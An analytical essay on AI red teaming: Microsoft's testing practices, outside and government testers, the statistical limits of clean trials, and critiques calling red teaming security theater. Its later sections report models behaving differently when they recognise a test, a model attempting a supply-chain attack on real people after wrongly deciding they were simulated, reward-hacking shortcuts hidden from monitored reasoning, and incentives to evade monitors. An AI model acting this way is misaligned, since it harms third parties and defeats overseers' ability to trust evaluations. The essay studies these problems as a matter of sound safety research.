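One test for gender bias in an image generator shows how the work can be divided. Testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The repetition matters because a single picture of a male boss could be chance, but 50 out of 50 would be a pattern.

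The paper's strongest claim is that "only human operators" can assess the full range of ways people might interact with AI. Its authors are human operators themselves, and their evidence comes from cases in their own work rather than a trial comparing people with software. Some of the work they reserve for people in 2025 may later be automated, as gradual escalation was. The need for someone to decide what counts as harm seems likely to last longer, because that is a choice about values that a more accurate scorer wouldn't settle.

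Human testing also exposes red teamers to a great deal of disturbing material. The authors say red teamers need the freedom to step away and support for their mental health. Westerhoff values PyRIT partly because it reduces this exposure.

### Outside specialists and government testers

In 2023 Microsoft promised independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment and said it would choose the testers itself (Microsoft, 2023). Letting a company choose its own examiner is a familiar weakness of audits, and it also applies to the outsiders Microsoft now brings in.

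There are more outside testers than there used to be. Over the year covered by its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, internal experts independent of the development team decide when to involve outsiders. Microsoft also explains there that outside evaluators sometimes get access to the model and sometimes review tests that Microsoft ran. Reviewing those tests can reveal bad reasoning in them, but not attacks that the tests left out.

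Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. In one part of the program, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, which can study whatever they think important and do not have to test Microsoft products. The other part, the only one that is red teaming in the ordinary sense, is a network of specialists who would join the red team's work on particular languages, regions or technical fields. Microsoft was still building this network at the time of the announcement, so there are no results yet to judge it by.

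Microsoft argues that no internal team can match the knowledge of all these people, and that outside expertise is "in many cases" essential. This is a notable concession, given how varied its own red team is. But the argument covers only what outsiders know. Outsiders also add credibility when they are free to publish unwelcome results, and the announcement includes no promise that the specialists can do so.

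Government testers come closer to that independence. Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a collaboration agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, which both evaluate advanced AI. The two agencies' staff have national-security expertise that companies often lack, and the developer doesn't pay them. Microsoft says they test its systems against attempted misuse and give feedback to strengthen the safeguards. By that account, they advise on a release but can't approve or block it.

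### Microsoft beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other large developers came to use a similar mix of methods, though they developed it in different ways. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. PyRIT used much the same loop two years later. Anthropic relied heavily on paid members of the public in its early work, and in 2022 it published nearly 39,000 of their attacks. OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024 it published one paper on how it organises external testers and another on training a model to find effective and varied attacks. Late that year the British and American government institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings.

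Microsoft and OpenAI also shared some of this work. Microsoft has described a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before their first release, under procedures dating from 2021. The two companies' early practices are therefore not fully separate examples.

All four companies have used both people and software for testing, but with different emphases. OpenAI turned to outside experts early, and Microsoft built a permanent central team and a public tool. The papers date from 2022 to 2024, so they are too old to show which company tests most thoroughly in 2026.

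The timing of tests is harder to compare because companies count different activities as testing. Microsoft now runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, on its frontier models during and after the first phase of training, after post-training, before deployment, and at least every six months. It tests a model adversarially for dangerous capabilities only if the model does well enough on these benchmarks. The benchmarks start much earlier than the Phi-3 red teaming, which began with release candidates, but they are a different kind of test. A company that ran the same benchmarks but reported only its red teaming would appear to start testing later than Microsoft.

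Differences in what companies publish can be just as misleading. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that review and red teaming covered every Phi release. A long technical report on Phi-3 includes attacker profiles and scores, so readers can judge that work for themselves. The one-line assurance about the whole family gives them too little to judge, although the testing behind it may have been equally good. When a model card omits red teaming, as the card for Microsoft's coding model does, the company may have skipped the work or just left it out of the card.

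Comparisons between companies would be much fairer if readers knew when testers first attacked the model, how many hours people spent testing it, whether outsiders used the model or only read reports about it, and whether those outsiders could publish without the developer's approval.

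## What red teaming can and cannot show about safety

One successful attack proves that a model can fail, but even a thousand unsuccessful attacks don't prove that it can't, because the next one might work. This limits how much red teaming can contribute to assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What a thousand clean trials show

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 prompts and get no harmful replies. If the chatbot fails on a fraction p of prompts and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

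$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure.

Red teaming rarely meets the conditions for even this bound. The bound assumes independent trials, and thirty variations on one idea are not independent. It also assumes that the scorer catches every harmful reply. If the scorer misses one in five, the bound rises to nearly 0.4%.

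The larger problem is that the bound describes an average over random prompts, while attackers choose theirs. If only one prompt in a billion gets past the safety training, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate will be negligible. But an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and post it on a forum, and it may then work for everyone who copies it.

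The bound is more useful for people who mean no harm, provided the test prompts resemble their prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when such a user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get the same text.

They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it, though people may not be able to find that prompt. A red team therefore can't show that no successful attack exists, only that attacks are hard to find.

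Bullwinkel and colleagues write that after finding a prompt that produces a harmful reply, they may not know how often it works, why it works or which other prompts would do the same. A developer who trains against that prompt therefore can't be sure of having fixed the cause. With an ordinary software flaw, an engineer can usually reproduce it, explain it and rate its severity.

### Phi-3.5 in four languages

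A red team's verdict can depend heavily on which attacks it tries. In tests, Phi-3.5-MoE resisted direct requests and well-known jailbreaks but not long role-plays. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* explains that the testers translated one set of prompts by hand to compare Chinese, Spanish and Dutch with English. Without the role-plays, they could have reported a clean result in all four languages.

The testers also tried role-plays specific to Dutch and Chinese culture. The model produced similar content when they prompted it in English, so the weakness was probably in how it handled role-play rather than a particular language.

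An automated benchmark of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language seems to contradict the finding that Phi-3.5-MoE behaved similarly across languages. The model refused 87.8% of the Spanish prompts but only 65.9% of the Chinese ones. However, on a separate test that asked it to continue harmful text, 0.7% of its Chinese replies and 0.8% of its Spanish replies received a severity score of moderate or higher. A model can fail to refuse a malicious prompt and still give a harmless reply. Mistral-Nemo, the comparison model, also refused far fewer Chinese prompts than Spanish ones, so the translations or GPT-4's judgement of the replies may explain part of the gap in refusals.

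The contributors warn that safety training in English may not carry over as well to languages with less training data, which they did not test extensively. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it carried over "surprisingly well" to the languages they did test. Since they did not expect this result in languages such as Dutch, they can't confidently predict it for others such as Swahili.

The Phi-3 contributors also say that they did not design or evaluate the models for every possible use. They ask other developers to assess the models further before using them in decisions about credit, jobs or housing, and to add safeguards where the models give legal or health advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people might use the same model to write fiction or summarise patient records. Testing for hate speech would not reveal that a model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries, an error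 that could kill a patient.

Microsoft justified releasing Phi-3 partly through testing and partly by arguing that the release added little risk, because larger models and other sources of information were already available. That argument is sensible for a small model, but a company releasing the most capable model in the world couldn't use it.

### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI red teaming is security theater, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six publicly reported exercises, including those on Bing Chat and GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers.

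All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published specific examples of what went wrong. Some testers worked for months, while recruits from the general public had 30 to 50 minutes per task. These recruits tended to return to subjects on which the model failed easily. Feffer and colleagues expect an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because it has conflicting interests. External testers might recommend it but often lack the power to enforce it.

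They object only to presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern, which they say verges on theater. They accept that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors, and they found that in every case it revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Feffer and colleagues found no blocked releases, but this is fairly weak evidence because they searched reports and news stories, where a model that a company quietly abandoned after testing would be unlikely to appear. A company that has fixed a fault also has a legitimate reason to release its model. Their more damaging finding is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the fault.

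They propose a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The Phi-3 report answers several of them well, including which attackers the testers imagined and which methods they used. It doesn't give the number of hours the testers spent or the level of risk that would have stopped the release. Harmful replies fell by 75%, but without that threshold nobody can say whether the fall was enough.

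The survey also suggests that one attack may not prove a failure, because when people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, someone has to decide before the attack can count as successful. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Just 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data.

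### Who decides what counts as a failure

That decision is a central concern of *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, starting with one at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. They argue that members of the public at such events can only test systems that companies have already built, and have no direct say in systems still in development. The alliance helped host the DEF CON event, so it is partly criticizing its own work, which makes the argument more persuasive.

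A February 2024 episode shows why the timing matters. Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Observers traced the pictures to a hidden fix that added words about diversity to users' prompts so that pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't show only white men. A red team could probably have found the problem with the soldiers quickly. But testing could not have settled how Gemini ought to portray chief executives, and Google chose an answer before the public could object.

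Repeated red teaming lets a company invite the people affected into an early round, while their objections can still change the training data. Microsoft's cycle doesn't require this. The Phi-3 red team did ask whether the model might make users uncomfortable or give them dangerous advice, but Microsoft employees answered on the users' behalf. Those questions helped determine what the next round of training should address.

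Singh and colleagues also want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model, as military and security red teams often do. A tester who only prompts the model won't learn, for example, that a manager ignored earlier findings.

### Raising the cost of an attack

The last of the eight lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete". They reject the idea that technical advances alone could guarantee safety, and borrow from cybersecurity the more modest aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

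They think repeated rounds of testing and fixing can raise that cost, and that continual purple teaming may raise it more than a single round of red teaming. Regulation can also raise it by requiring good security across the industry and punishing attackers.

They hope that prompt injection will become far less of a problem, as buffer overflows did. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker take control. Engineers reduced the problem through better design but never eliminated it. The comparison may be too hopeful, because engineers know what causes a buffer overflow, whereas red teamers, according to the same paper, have little insight into why a harmful prompt works.

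There is some evidence that safeguards can become harder to bypass. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had increased about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repeated red teaming. The extra hours also offer little protection if an expert publishes the jailbreak, because everyone else can then use it without repeating the work.

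The eighth lesson answers the statistical objection, since a developer who promises only to make attacks harder doesn't have to prove that none exist. It also answers part of the "security theater" charge, because Microsoft's red teamers don't present their work as sufficient. In 2023, Engler was similarly modest about generative AI in general, using the phrase "no total mitigation".

The complaints about disclosure and release decisions remain, because a company could agree that security work never ends and still publish no threshold, hide its results and release whatever it likes. The lesson also doesn't settle who should define harm. It offers little to innocent users, because making attacks harder doesn't affect people who aren't attacking. To protect them, a developer needs a low failure rate in ordinary conversations.

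A developer could at least make the aim measurable by reporting how many hours a new red team needed to break each version. If that number stopped rising, another round of the same kind of red teaming would be hard to justify.

### Models that recognise a test

Two further problems, which researchers documented in 2026, concern the method itself. Engler has made no known statement about either.

Red teaming is informative only if a model behaves in the test much as it will in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-release tests had found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Some recent models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic examined its Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated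 audit, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised that it was being tested. Readers need to know the direction of the effect as well as its size. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it recognises a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

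The opposite can also happen. During one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

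Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage. Test awareness therefore makes the original asymmetry worse, because a clean result becomes weaker evidence of safety while a failure still counts.

Repeated rounds might even add to the problem. A model trained on hundreds of red-team conversations may learn to be careful with prompts that look like red teaming and remain careless elsewhere. Testers can check for this by making the same request in an obvious test and in something closer to an ordinary customer's conversation, then comparing the results. The Phi-3 paper reports no such comparison. This check probably mattered less for a small chatbot in 2024 than it does for an agent that can act on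 other people's computers.

### Faults that training hides

Training against a visible fault can also remove the signs of it and leave the fault in place. Google reported an example when it released its safety findings on Gemini 4 Argon, the subject of *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google analysed an existing run to estimate what happens when training acts on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

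Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, however, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have mistaken the change for a great success. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, open mentions stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

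This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. It penalised written reasoning, whereas the Phi-3 team trained on replies. In both cases, developers risk training against one measure of a fault and then using the same measure to decide whether they have fixed it.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that the danger follows from the incentives in training. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task. If it obeys the safety rules, it succeeds half the time and earns 0.5 points on average. If it breaks them, it always succeeds, but a monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 2 points for each. Breaking the rules then earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 points, so training will favour it. If the developers raise the detection rate to 30%, that average falls to 0.4 and obedience earns more. But the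 agent may then learn to evade the monitor, and once detection drops below 25%, violations earn more again. Baum concludes that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive, and that more training can make an agent less safe.

Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives rather than an experiment, and it applies to some of Microsoft's models more than others. Phi-3 learned from fixed pairs of good and bad replies, with no reward for completing a task by forbidden means. MAI-Thinking-1 is closer to Baum's case because Microsoft AI later trained it with reinforcement learning, where a violation that the scoring programs missed could still earn a good score.

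A developer can guard against this by keeping one group of testers whose findings never enter the training data. If that group also finds fewer failures after a fix, the improvement is probably real. But the developer will sometimes learn of a serious fault from this group, and training against it would make the test less independent.
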